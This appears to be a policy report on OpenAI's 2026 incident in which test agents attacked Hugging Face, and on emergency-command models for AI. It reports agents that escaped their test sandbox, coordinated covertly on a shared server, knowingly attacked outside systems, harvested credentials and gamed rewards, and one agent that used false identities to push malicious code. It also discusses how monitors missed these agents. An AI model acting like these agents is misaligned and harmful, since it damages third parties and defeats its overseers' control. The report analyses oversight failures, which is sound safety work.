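The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products, to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes four occasions when staff saw that something was wrong, either in such tests or in earlier training.

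| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | Who saw it | What they did | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an internal server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | "An internal team" | OpenAI describes no action | Which team it was and whom it told |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning of the internal network | On-call response staff | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop | Who received the advice |
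| 5 July | The same server out of action, with signs of an intruder | Incident responders | Took it offline and repaired it | Who approved restarting the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving internal accounts | Incident responders | Began stopping the tests | Who gave the order |

The message board was the most important clue, because agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were using it to share what they had learned. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. But a team at the company had already seen an agent using it in May, and the people who responded on 27 June had traced the network scanning to it.

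The decision of 27 June is the closest anyone came to using a stop power before the attack. OpenAI says on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, whereas Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they determined it. If the staff made the decision, they had the authority to halt the run and used it to let the run continue. Otherwise, somebody else held that authority, and OpenAI doesn't name that person.

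The responders should not be judged too harshly, because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, and tracing the alarm to such a test gave them a fairly innocent explanation. OpenAI does not disclose how many similar alarms its staff handled that month, so outsiders can't tell whether this one stood out. But agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before and kept it for nine days. OpenAI discovered this only after the agents' traffic had overloaded the server and put it out of action.

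Staff responded quickly on 5 July, taking the server offline and revoking the agents' credentials. On 6 July they told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

### How long it took to stop

OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about an intrusion into the company's own network on 19 July at 12.03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17.37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and extended their control over OpenAI's research systems. The separate attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and nobody at first connected the two incidents.

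The models kept running after the tests stopped. OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the main model and closely related models by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which staff had found running at low volume, so the last known copy ran for ten days after the alarm. The officer in the first section had the same problem. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

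It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI helped end the attack itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a large share of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, but they could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' remaining access on 13 July.

### What the outside investigators could look at

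Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They took no fee, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the 700 recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

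The investigators reported very little about who could have stopped the agents, because the agreed scope excluded that question. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sighting in May and the slow halt on 19 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and behaviour, or the test. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. Wijk and colleagues disclosed all of this, and said they had weighed the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again.

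The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's broader proposal, in which outsiders would also examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

For now, almost everything known about decisions inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. Its report focuses on technical lessons, and the company is separately reviewing how its staff handled the early signals. State attorneys general may learn more. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that others had asked it to preserve internal documents. A subpoena can require OpenAI to name the people who made particular decisions, whom its report did not identify.

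### Why the victim noticed first

An outsider running commands on Hugging Face's servers was plainly out of place. At OpenAI, the same agents were supposed to be attacking software, so staff had to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which carries Reuters' reporting, describes OpenAI as struggling to monitor several fast-moving tests at once. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when asked.

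Hugging Face also found the attack hard to detect. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts and links weak signals. A later account, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, describes thousands of faint signals, with the successful line of attack hidden among thousands of failures. The attack ran from a Saturday to the following Monday. Hugging Face then improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

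Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder it could not identify, and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI had the intruder's records but did not know that anyone else had been attacked. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it got in touch again about some Hugging Face credentials that its investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

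Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it, or whether anyone there had tried to ask about it before 20 July.

Outsiders also found signs of earlier activity. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts found the evidence consistent with the agents' behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company's August report describes. Nobody found evidence that the probing had led to a breach.

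A regulator that relies on a developer's own monitoring would therefore have learned of this attack late, probably from the newspapers. Relying on victims would not be much better. Hugging Face is an AI company with specialists and enough computing power to run a large model on its own machines, and it needed both because the commercial models it tried first refused, on safety grounds, to analyse the attack. Services Australia did not detect the agent in its Medicare portal.

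Developers can also see evidence that no victim can, such as a model's written reasoning. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read this reasoning and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents but, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), not these tests. The company believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, and the outside investigators did not assess the safeguards, so it is uncertain how well the monitors of early July would have done.

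### What OpenAI paused

In July, OpenAI stopped the main model behind the attack and its derivatives. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. During the two-week pause, which it announced on 18 August, the company moved staff to security and safety work. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026).

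Before restarting that run, OpenAI wanted to train and test on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would act as intended. It did not specify what evidence would be enough. OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account of the pause and does not name any person or committee that ordered it.

A wider pause followed in September. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed it to an agent that bypassed a restriction on internet access during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only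 once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the decision to end the pause with the company itself.

### A new rule for doubtful cases

The most severe alerts from the reasoning monitors now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. The most useful change may be that OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

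The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. A page at 12.03 would have led to a pause by 12.33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that the page was sent promptly, that the tests could be halted, and that the rule, which OpenAI describes for its reasoning monitors, also applied to the security tool. The effect on 27 June is less certain. The alarm was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but tired staff might still have called it false after tracing it to a hacking test. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that require escalation, and it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board.

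The rule also risks a volunteer's dilemma, in which each team waits for another to act. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and expects "those teams" to pause the activity, without specifying which should do it. The research team may also be reluctant to interrupt its own experiment. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. Such a system could serve as the deputy, since it would end the test even when a person might hesitate to annoy colleagues.

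In August, OpenAI was still planning how to assign authority. It promised to specify which teams must join a response and to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems, notifying victims and approving a restart. It did not publish the name or job title of anyone who would hold those rights. An internal group of safety leaders advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees its safety practices.

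### Missing roles or faulty technology

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company reached a more technical conclusion, that alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) had failed as much as security had. If the company is right, clearer roles might have made little difference.

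There is good evidence that with better training and ordinary safeguards, staff might never have had to decide whether to stop the agents. During training, some agents had earned rewards for getting round the limits of their tasks, and this behaviour became more common as training went on. The test then included tasks that may have been impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls of its public ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

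The events of early July support the same conclusion. People with the authority to act found an intrusion, shut down the affected server within a day and repaired it, but the agents were back on the internet soon after the tests resumed. The agents' speed is another difficulty. Once they could run commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator control across several groups of machines. An officer who slept for eight of those hours would have been unavailable for most of that time.

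But the technical account doesn't explain why the repair of 5 July was so narrow. The responders treated the problem as a software flaw, which a competent team can fix in two days. If they had known that agents had been coordinating and reaching the internet since May, they would have had reason to suspect the models as well as the server, and a software repair would have looked inadequate. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody had yet understood these wider implications, and that weaknesses in escalating early signs contributed to the incident.

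Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have achieved little by itself, because the attack came from new runs that began on 7 July. Closing the message board and the route to the internet in late May might have done more, by changing what the model that drove the attack learned. By Willison's timeline, that model went into training in June, while both channels were still open, and OpenAI thinks the training reinforced its habit of using such channels. Wiedermann-Moeller's view that catching the behaviour in May could have prevented the July attack is therefore reasonable, though he knows in hindsight which of that month's odd events mattered.

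Some of the technical failures were also failures to make someone responsible for a decision. Either someone chose to run these tests without the reasoning monitors, or nobody had the job of considering whether to use them. Dennis Thompson's overseers would have been useful here.

OpenAI had watchers who could shut down a server, so the claim that it had nobody in place is too strong. It seems to have lacked a person whom both the May team and the June responders had to tell, and who had to approve the tests before they restarted on 7 July. That person could still have made the wrong decision, but would have known that agents had been breaking out for six weeks, not just that a server had crashed over a holiday weekend.

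## Emergency command: the wildfire model and the plans drafted for AI

Fire services in California faced a similar problem in 1970. Over 13 days that autumn, wildfires killed 16 people, destroyed about 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres. Plenty of firefighters responded, but they came from federal, state, county and city services that used different radio frequencies, terms for the same equipment and chains of command. Some supervisors had far more people reporting to them than they could direct, and it was often unclear who had final authority.

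Congress then paid the US Forest Service to develop a better system with the state and local services of southern California. They produced the Incident Command System, which fire services tested and adopted over the following decade. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government required its own agencies to use the system and made adopting it a condition of emergency preparedness grants to states and cities.

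### How incident command works

The first qualified person to reach a fire takes command and announces it over the radio. She may be the captain of a single engine, and she stays in charge until somebody relieves her, even if a more senior officer arrives. That officer can leave her in charge or take over. If he takes over, she briefs him on the situation, the objectives and where everyone is, and they tell all the crews that command has changed and when.

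Everyone takes orders from one supervisor, and each supervisor has between three and seven subordinates, ideally about five. With five at every level, a commander speaks directly to five people and reaches 155 through three layers (5 + 25 + 125). On a small fire, she plans and orders supplies herself, and appoints heads of operations, planning, logistics and finance only when the work becomes too much for her.

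A safety officer reports to the commander but can stop an unsafe act immediately without asking her. It makes sense to give this power to someone who isn't running the operation, because a commander trying to save a street may not be the best judge of whether her crews should still be in it.

A large fire can burn across a national forest, a county and a city at once, and each has a fire service with legal authority over its own land. The services then form a unified command, in which each keeps its legal authority and names a commander. The commanders work from the same place, agree on a single set of objectives and appoint one operations chief to direct the crews.

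Incident command also gives the commander someone to answer to. When a visiting team takes over a wildfire, the official responsible for the land signs a letter that delegates authority to the team and sets limits and priorities. The team answers to that official and returns control at the end.

Under these rules, the OpenAI staff who "advised" on 27 June that a test did not need to stop would either have been in command themselves or have known who was.

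### Does it work?

In a 2001 study of a California fire department, management scholars Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found that crews could quickly resize their organisation and move people between roles, and could improvise within limits. The 9/11 Commission partly credited the incident command system for the response at the Pentagon, which it judged better coordinated than the one in New York. But it also credited trust among the local services and noted that the Pentagon was an easier site to manage.

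The two explanations are hard to separate because services that use incident command well have usually trained together for years. Nobody has assigned command systems to disasters at random, and Jessica Jensen and William Waugh found surprisingly little research on incident command when they reviewed it in 2014.

The best-known criticism comes from Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre, who in 2006 evaluated how federal urban search and rescue teams had used the system in nine disasters. They called it a partial solution. It worked best when the responders already formed a community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerged during the response.

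The response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, met none of these conditions. Federal policy already called for incident command, but many of the officials involved had little or no training in it. Unified command also requires the people with legal authority to agree to share it. The governor of Louisiana commanded the National Guard while active-duty troops answered to their own general, and she turned down a White House proposal to put both forces under one officer.

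An AI emergency would probably look more like Hurricane Katrina than a brush fire. The developer, the cloud provider, the victim and the government may never have dealt with one another, and none of them has a routine for such an emergency, so there is good reason to doubt that they could run the full command system. The simplest rules are more promising because a company can adopt them alone. Under these rules, the first qualified person takes charge, and nobody changes the commander without telling everyone.

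### Five plans for AI

Researchers began to propose emergency plans for AI before a serious AI emergency had occurred. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to urgent threats from AI. In one of its scenarios, employees of an AI company are worried about a new model but don't know whom in government to contact. A year later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed a suitable emergency response plan among about 400 open research questions.

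Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) later wrote *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Loss of control here means that human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes building on China's existing emergency system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the most extreme incidents by type and severity.

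The fourth is an official set of ten practices for incidents that arise while a company trains or tests highly capable agents. The US standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published it on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices in detail.

| Plan | Trigger | Who decides | What they may order | What is left blank |
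|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | "Red lines" that the government should fix in advance | A new emergency unit raises the alarm with national security advisers | The response plan for that scenario | The red lines, and who activates the plan |
| Somani and colleagues | None agreed; developers should define one | Developers, in coordination with governments | Rapid and flexible containment | The point at which an incident becomes an emergency |
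| Zhang and colleagues | A model crosses a danger threshold in testing | The developer, bound by its earlier commitments | Safeguards chosen in advance for that threshold | Command once an emergency has begun |
| Gruetzemacher | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly | Officials with national security authority; for accidents, automatic rules | Anything from closer monitoring to shutting down power supplies | Which officials, and how they establish that control is lost |
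| NIST, NSA and CISA | An agent takes significant uninstructed action that breaches its operator's controls | The operator; its senior leaders decide on starts and restarts | Shutting down agents, pausing similar ones and revoking credentials | What outsiders may do if the operator does nothing |

None of the five plans gives a named office outside the developer the authority to order a halt, partly because a research paper can't appoint anyone and the three agencies wrote voluntary guidance. The plans also define an emergency differently, so an incident that meets one plan's trigger may fall well outside another's.

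The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these triggers differ. It would clearly have been a control incident under the October practices, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test without instructions to do so. It would probably not have met Gruetzemacher's trigger, because OpenAI regained control and nobody would call the damage catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues' proposal depends on test results, so the breach itself would not have triggered a response, though a dangerous score on an earlier test might have.

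### What the research proposals settle

Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They wanted developers to define the steps and practise them regularly. They asked governments only to "consider" mandatory reporting, the same weak wording that Australia's review used a year later. Their advice was sound, but it let companies set the threshold for an emergency response even though they would suffer most from triggering one.

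Zhang and colleagues started from a government that had more of the emergency plans and rules in place. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

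The proposal adds frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model turns out to have particular dangerous abilities. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make these policies compulsory. They compare the policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and acknowledge that these fit the first two phases. The policies let people make the hard decision while they are calm, but an engineer who finds an agent in someone else's network needs a plan for the third phase.

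For that phase, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. Accidents require automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, while an adversarial system requires deliberate, authorised escalation because it will adapt to whatever the responders do.

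The two types need different decision-makers, so somebody must first determine which one they face, and that may be very hard. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway, but the attack also grew out of a flawed test and an open message board. A responder in the first hour could have argued for either type. Gruetzemacher calls detection and verification crucial but treats both as beyond the scope of his framework. He suggests in passing that the catastrophic cases he has in mind may often be easier to recognise. By the time they are recognised, though, less drastic responses may no longer be enough.

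He also points out that officials are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know society can survive it. Food reserves and spare power capacity therefore affect whether a commander would use her authority. Governments can build both without settling any argument about AI.

### The October practices

The American agencies write "super intelligence" where almost everyone else writes "AI" because a recent executive order directed them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Their work on AI incident response goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quote the plan's call to add AI to existing incident response doctrine in the public and private sectors.

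Under the practices, an operator should assess the risk before a training run or test, and senior leaders should be satisfied with it. The operator should also hold drills, score incidents by severity and give outsiders a way to report problems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor failures as well as for misbehaving agents. This matters because most organisations treat a broken alarm as a maintenance job and keep working.

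The rules on restarting would have made the most difference at OpenAI, which resumed its hacking test two days after it found signs of an intruder. Under the practices, an operator checks that its controls work, tests whether they would have caught the incident, and writes down its decision and the risk it accepts. Senior leaders must be satisfied before the agents run again. Senior leaders at OpenAI could still have approved the restart, since the people leading the response didn't know about the agents' message board, but they would have had a reason to ask what the intruder was.

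The agencies also define near misses as events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. This definition gives a company a reason to record an event like the one in late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet, even though nobody had yet been harmed.

The definition of a control incident requires the action to be "uninstructed", which excludes anything an adversary caused, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page the agent reads. Investigators have good reasons to separate the two cases, but responders can't always do so in the first hour. A company whose emergency plan takes effect only for control incidents could waste that hour classifying the incident. It would be better to put the same person in command in both cases and determine the cause afterwards.

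Published accounts of the practices mention senior leadership but not who gives the order to stop outside working hours, so companies must decide that themselves. They can also ignore the document, since *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, in Eurasia Review, notes that it is voluntary and creates no new duty to report. A National Law Review article predicts that it will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct anyway, which could give it some force in court. The same article advises companies to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, to protect legal privilege. That advice is hard to reconcile with the practice of sharing timelines and transcripts with victims.

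*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, argues that the document's main omission is the victims. He counts roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those outsiders was training or testing an agent, so none belonged to the document's main audience. Mitiga sells security services to such organisations, but the gap is real. Under the practices, a developer should notify its victims, but there is no guidance for a hospital or a benefits agency on whom to put in charge when the notice arrives.

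Outsiders sometimes have to stop an AI agent. In July, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, Eurasia Review reports. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had no role in any emergency plan, refused.

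### Choosing the lead department in advance

The UK government's *Amber Book* (2025) sets out how central government handles crises, including who is in charge. Local responders deal with most emergencies. If an emergency needs national leadership, a lead government department takes charge, and a companion document lists which department leads for each kind of emergency. For the most serious crises, the Cabinet Office coordinates the whole government through its briefing rooms, known as COBR.

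The rule would have helped in Canberra, where it was unclear who should tell the prime minister's office about OpenAI's agent. It is harder to apply to AI because departments may disagree about what kind of emergency they are facing. An agent that disrupts a hospital's drug supply could be a health emergency, a cyber attack or a technology failure, and three departments could each reasonably expect another to lead. The government could avoid this by naming one department to take every AI incident first and pass it on later if necessary, much as the captain of the first engine does.

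British officials can also act before harm occurs, because the law defines an emergency as an event that causes "or may cause" serious damage. The UK government distinguishes crises that build up over days or months from those that arrive with little or no warning. The Hugging Face breach fitted both descriptions, since it was sudden for the victim but signs had been building inside OpenAI for six weeks. A lead department would have seen only a sudden breach unless OpenAI had told it about those signs.

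The *Amber Book* assumes that responders close to the event can handle the first stage of an emergency. If the emergency involves an AI agent, those responders may be employees of a foreign company. A lead department can coordinate British officials, but that role gives it no control over the company's computers.

### What exercises and comparisons show

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation in Washington. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments responding to ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed. In the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participant Peter Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. He also doubted that anyone could write one to cover every scenario.

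His doubt is reasonable, but incident command isn't meant to cover every scenario. It establishes only who the commander is and leaves decisions about the fire to her. A short document that names the commander, her deputy and the limits of their authority would have been useful in most versions of the Washington exercise.

CISA has also held its first exercise on AI incidents, which SecurityWeek describes in *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The four-hour exercise, held with industry, simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. It was a valuable test of how companies and officials share information, but it didn't test whether a company will halt its own profitable agent when an official asks it to.

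The basic division of labour was still unsettled in May 2026, when NIST held a workshop with more than 400 people. Participants wanted clear responsibilities among vendors and their partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that they discussed exercises based on agent failures and contracts specifying who must notify whom.

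*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, makes the widest comparison. It covers public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The gaps were also especially clear in emergency response and cross-border exercises. Governments may have secret plans that such a survey can't find. But a reporting channel is of little use if companies don't know it exists, so its absence from public documents is fairly good evidence that it is missing.

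Countries seem to have created offices faster than they have given them emergency procedures. A ranking in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests a plausible reason, which is that people regard incident response playbooks as cheap and useful work that can wait. More than 20 leaders and experts in the field ranked possible projects, and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that might profit from some of the recommendations.

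### Six hours with and without a commander

In another invented case, a developer is trialling an agent that orders medicines for forty hospitals. At 1 a.m. on a Sunday, a pharmacist finds that the agent has cancelled her insulin order and placed a larger one in the name of a hospital outside the trial. Stopping the agent everywhere would leave forty pharmacies ordering by telephone in the morning, even if the alarm turned out to be false.

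| Time | Nobody has command | Somebody has command |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | The pharmacist calls a helpline, and a clerk opens a routine ticket | The pharmacist calls a number that reaches the developer's duty engineer |
| 1.30 | An engineer notices a login that shouldn't exist and posts it in a chat channel | The engineer declares an incident, takes command and stops the agent at that one hospital |
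| 2.30 | The security team looks for a hacker while the engineer looks for a software fault | The engineer briefs the duty director, who takes command; they tell everyone involved, and one team checks both explanations |
| 3.30 | A product manager suspends the agent | The director and the hospitals' on-call executive form a unified command and agree that no patient may miss a dose |
| 4.30 | A customer manager hears complaints and switches the agent back on | They stop the agent everywhere and ask pharmacists to check their orders by hand |
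| 7.00 | The day manager arrives to find the agent running and three accounts of what happened | They brief the day team; the agent stays off until a named executive outside the trial approves a restart |

In the left-hand column, everyone is active. Two people make decisions about stopping the agent, but neither knows about the other, and the second decision cancels the first. This failure differs from that of the bystanders who each wait for someone else, and adding more conscientious staff could make it worse.

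The events in the right-hand column depend on arrangements made months earlier, without which naming a commander would have achieved little. The pharmacist had the right number, the engineer could stop the agent at one hospital without asking permission, and the developer knew how to reach the hospitals' executive at night.

The example also favors the commander because the danger was real. If the strange order had been a clerk's typing error, forty pharmacies would have spent Sunday on the telephone for nothing. Stopping one hospital first limits that wasted effort while the engineer investigates. A single commander can also cling to a wrong theory, whereas two uncoordinated teams would at least pursue two theories. Her deputy and the hospitals' executive therefore need to feel free to contradict her.

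### Where an AI incident differs from a fire

Fire officers can generally enter private land to fight a fire without the landowner's consent. Unlike a fire, an AI agent belongs to a company, which also controls the machines it runs on and the records that show what it is doing. Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out of its own servers but could not stop them elsewhere.

Under unified command, the commanders at a wildfire can work as equals because each has legal authority. If a government official shares command with a developer's director but has no power to order a halt, the official can only advise while the director decides. The director also works for the company that loses money if the agent stops. To help with this, the company's board could sign a letter of delegation in advance, allowing the duty officer to halt any run for, say, 48 hours without commercial approval, with limits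 on that power and a review afterwards. Such a letter is weaker than a law because the board can withdraw it.

Speed is another difference. Wildfire teams commonly plan in periods of 12 or 24 hours, while OpenAI's agents took over several groups of Hugging Face's machines in about 12 hours. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. In the worst cases, a commander who waits for a proper briefing will act too late.

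Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers are the natural way to handle accidents. For most of the trading day, for example, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, so nobody has to deliberate while prices are falling. People still decide, but they do so in advance, when they set the threshold, and again when they choose whether to restart. A fixed rule suits cases where an unnecessary stop does little harm and is easy to reverse, but few people would want one to cut the power to a city.

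The hardest difference between wildfires and AI emergencies is that people overseeing AI may not know whether there is an emergency at all. A fire commander may misjudge which way a fire will spread, but she can usually see smoke. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious scanning on 27 June and traced it to a test in which hacking was expected. Somani and colleagues add that a model may behave differently in tests than in use, so a good test record is weak evidence that an alarm is false. The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence.

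Poor information can also lead responders to shut down too much. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that if an organisation can't tell how far an AI incident has spread, it may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. After one or two unnecessary suspensions like the one that affected the forty pharmacies, a company may quietly raise its threshold for declaring an incident.

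Fire services send an engine to an automatic alarm before anyone knows whether there is a fire, and accept that many of these trips will be unnecessary. A developer could similarly let a duty officer order a small, reversible halt on suspicion alone, and require stronger evidence for a wide one. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for doubtful alerts is a step in this direction. It will last only if the company treats a half-hour pause that turns up nothing as a normal part of running the test. If the officer who ordered the pause faces prolonged complaints, she will probably wait longer next time.

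## Workplace safety representatives: elected watchers who can stop dangerous work

In Sweden, Norway, Australia and New Zealand, among other countries, employees choose colleagues to look out for danger at work, and a statute lets these safety representatives stop dangerous work even if the employer objects. Because the power comes from statute, the employer cannot take it back, as a board could if it had allowed its duty officer to halt an AI test. Safety representatives are probably the most developed existing case of representatives who both watch an organisation and can halt what it does.

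Sweden has about 96,000 safety representatives, according to the unions' own figures in *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report by the national work environment authority, Arbetsmiljöverket, on how to recruit more. Their power to stop dangerous work dates from 1974. Kjellberg (2019) places its introduction in a period when unions were becoming more radical, rationalisation was adding to stress at work, and miners in the northern ore fields had gone on strike.

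### Who the representatives are

Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977) requires at least one safety representative in every workplace with five or more regular employees. The local union that has a collective agreement with the employer appoints the representative, or the employees do if there is no such union. According to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, the representative normally serves for three years, represents everyone in the union's area, including non-members, and can lose the post at any time if the union withdraws its support.

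Australia's federal government and most of its states have nearly identical Work Health and Safety Acts, under which the members of a work group elect their representative. According to the union guide *At a Glance Your Rights/Obligations*, a union runs the election if most of the workers ask for this. In Hanna Pitkin's terms, representatives in both countries are authorised by the people they act for and must answer to them, unlike an engineer whom a developer appoints to look after the public.

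The Swedish Act also entitles the representative to whatever paid leave the role requires and to see the documents she needs. The employer must tell her about any change that affects safety in her area, and she takes part in planning new equipment and working methods. OSHwiki describes a 40-hour basic training course on full pay. She has a duty of confidentiality, so an AI developer could not simply object that its systems are too secret for an elected employee to see.

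The Swedish brochure *Skyddsombud* adds that a safety representative is not responsible for the work environment. The employer keeps that responsibility and can't transfer it to her.

### How a stop works

Suppose a representative at a sawmill finds a saw without its guard. She asks the manager to fix it and he refuses. If the danger to somebody's life or health is immediate and serious, chapter 6, section 7 of the Act allows her to stop the sawing until the authority decides.

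The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* sets out the next steps. The representative tells the manager which section of the Act she is using, and writes down what she reported and why. If the manager now accepts that the saw is dangerous, they put the guard back, and work resumes once she agrees that it is safe. Nobody has to inform the authority. If the manager still disagrees, he calls the authority, which normally inspects the same day or the next and sometimes decides by telephone. It either prohibits the work or lets it resume at once. Both sides can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

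The saw stays off while the representative and the manager argue, so the representative has full power to stop the work. It also matters that the manager has to call the inspector, because he loses money every hour the saw is off and will presumably call quickly. If the saw kept running until an inspector arrived, he would have a reason to delay the inspection.

For less urgent dangers, the representative can ask the employer for a specific improvement or an investigation. The employer must immediately confirm the request in writing and answer it without delay. If no answer comes within a reasonable time, she can take the matter to the authority, which must then consider an order or a ban. If an employer ignores a ban already in force, she can stop the work herself without asking again.

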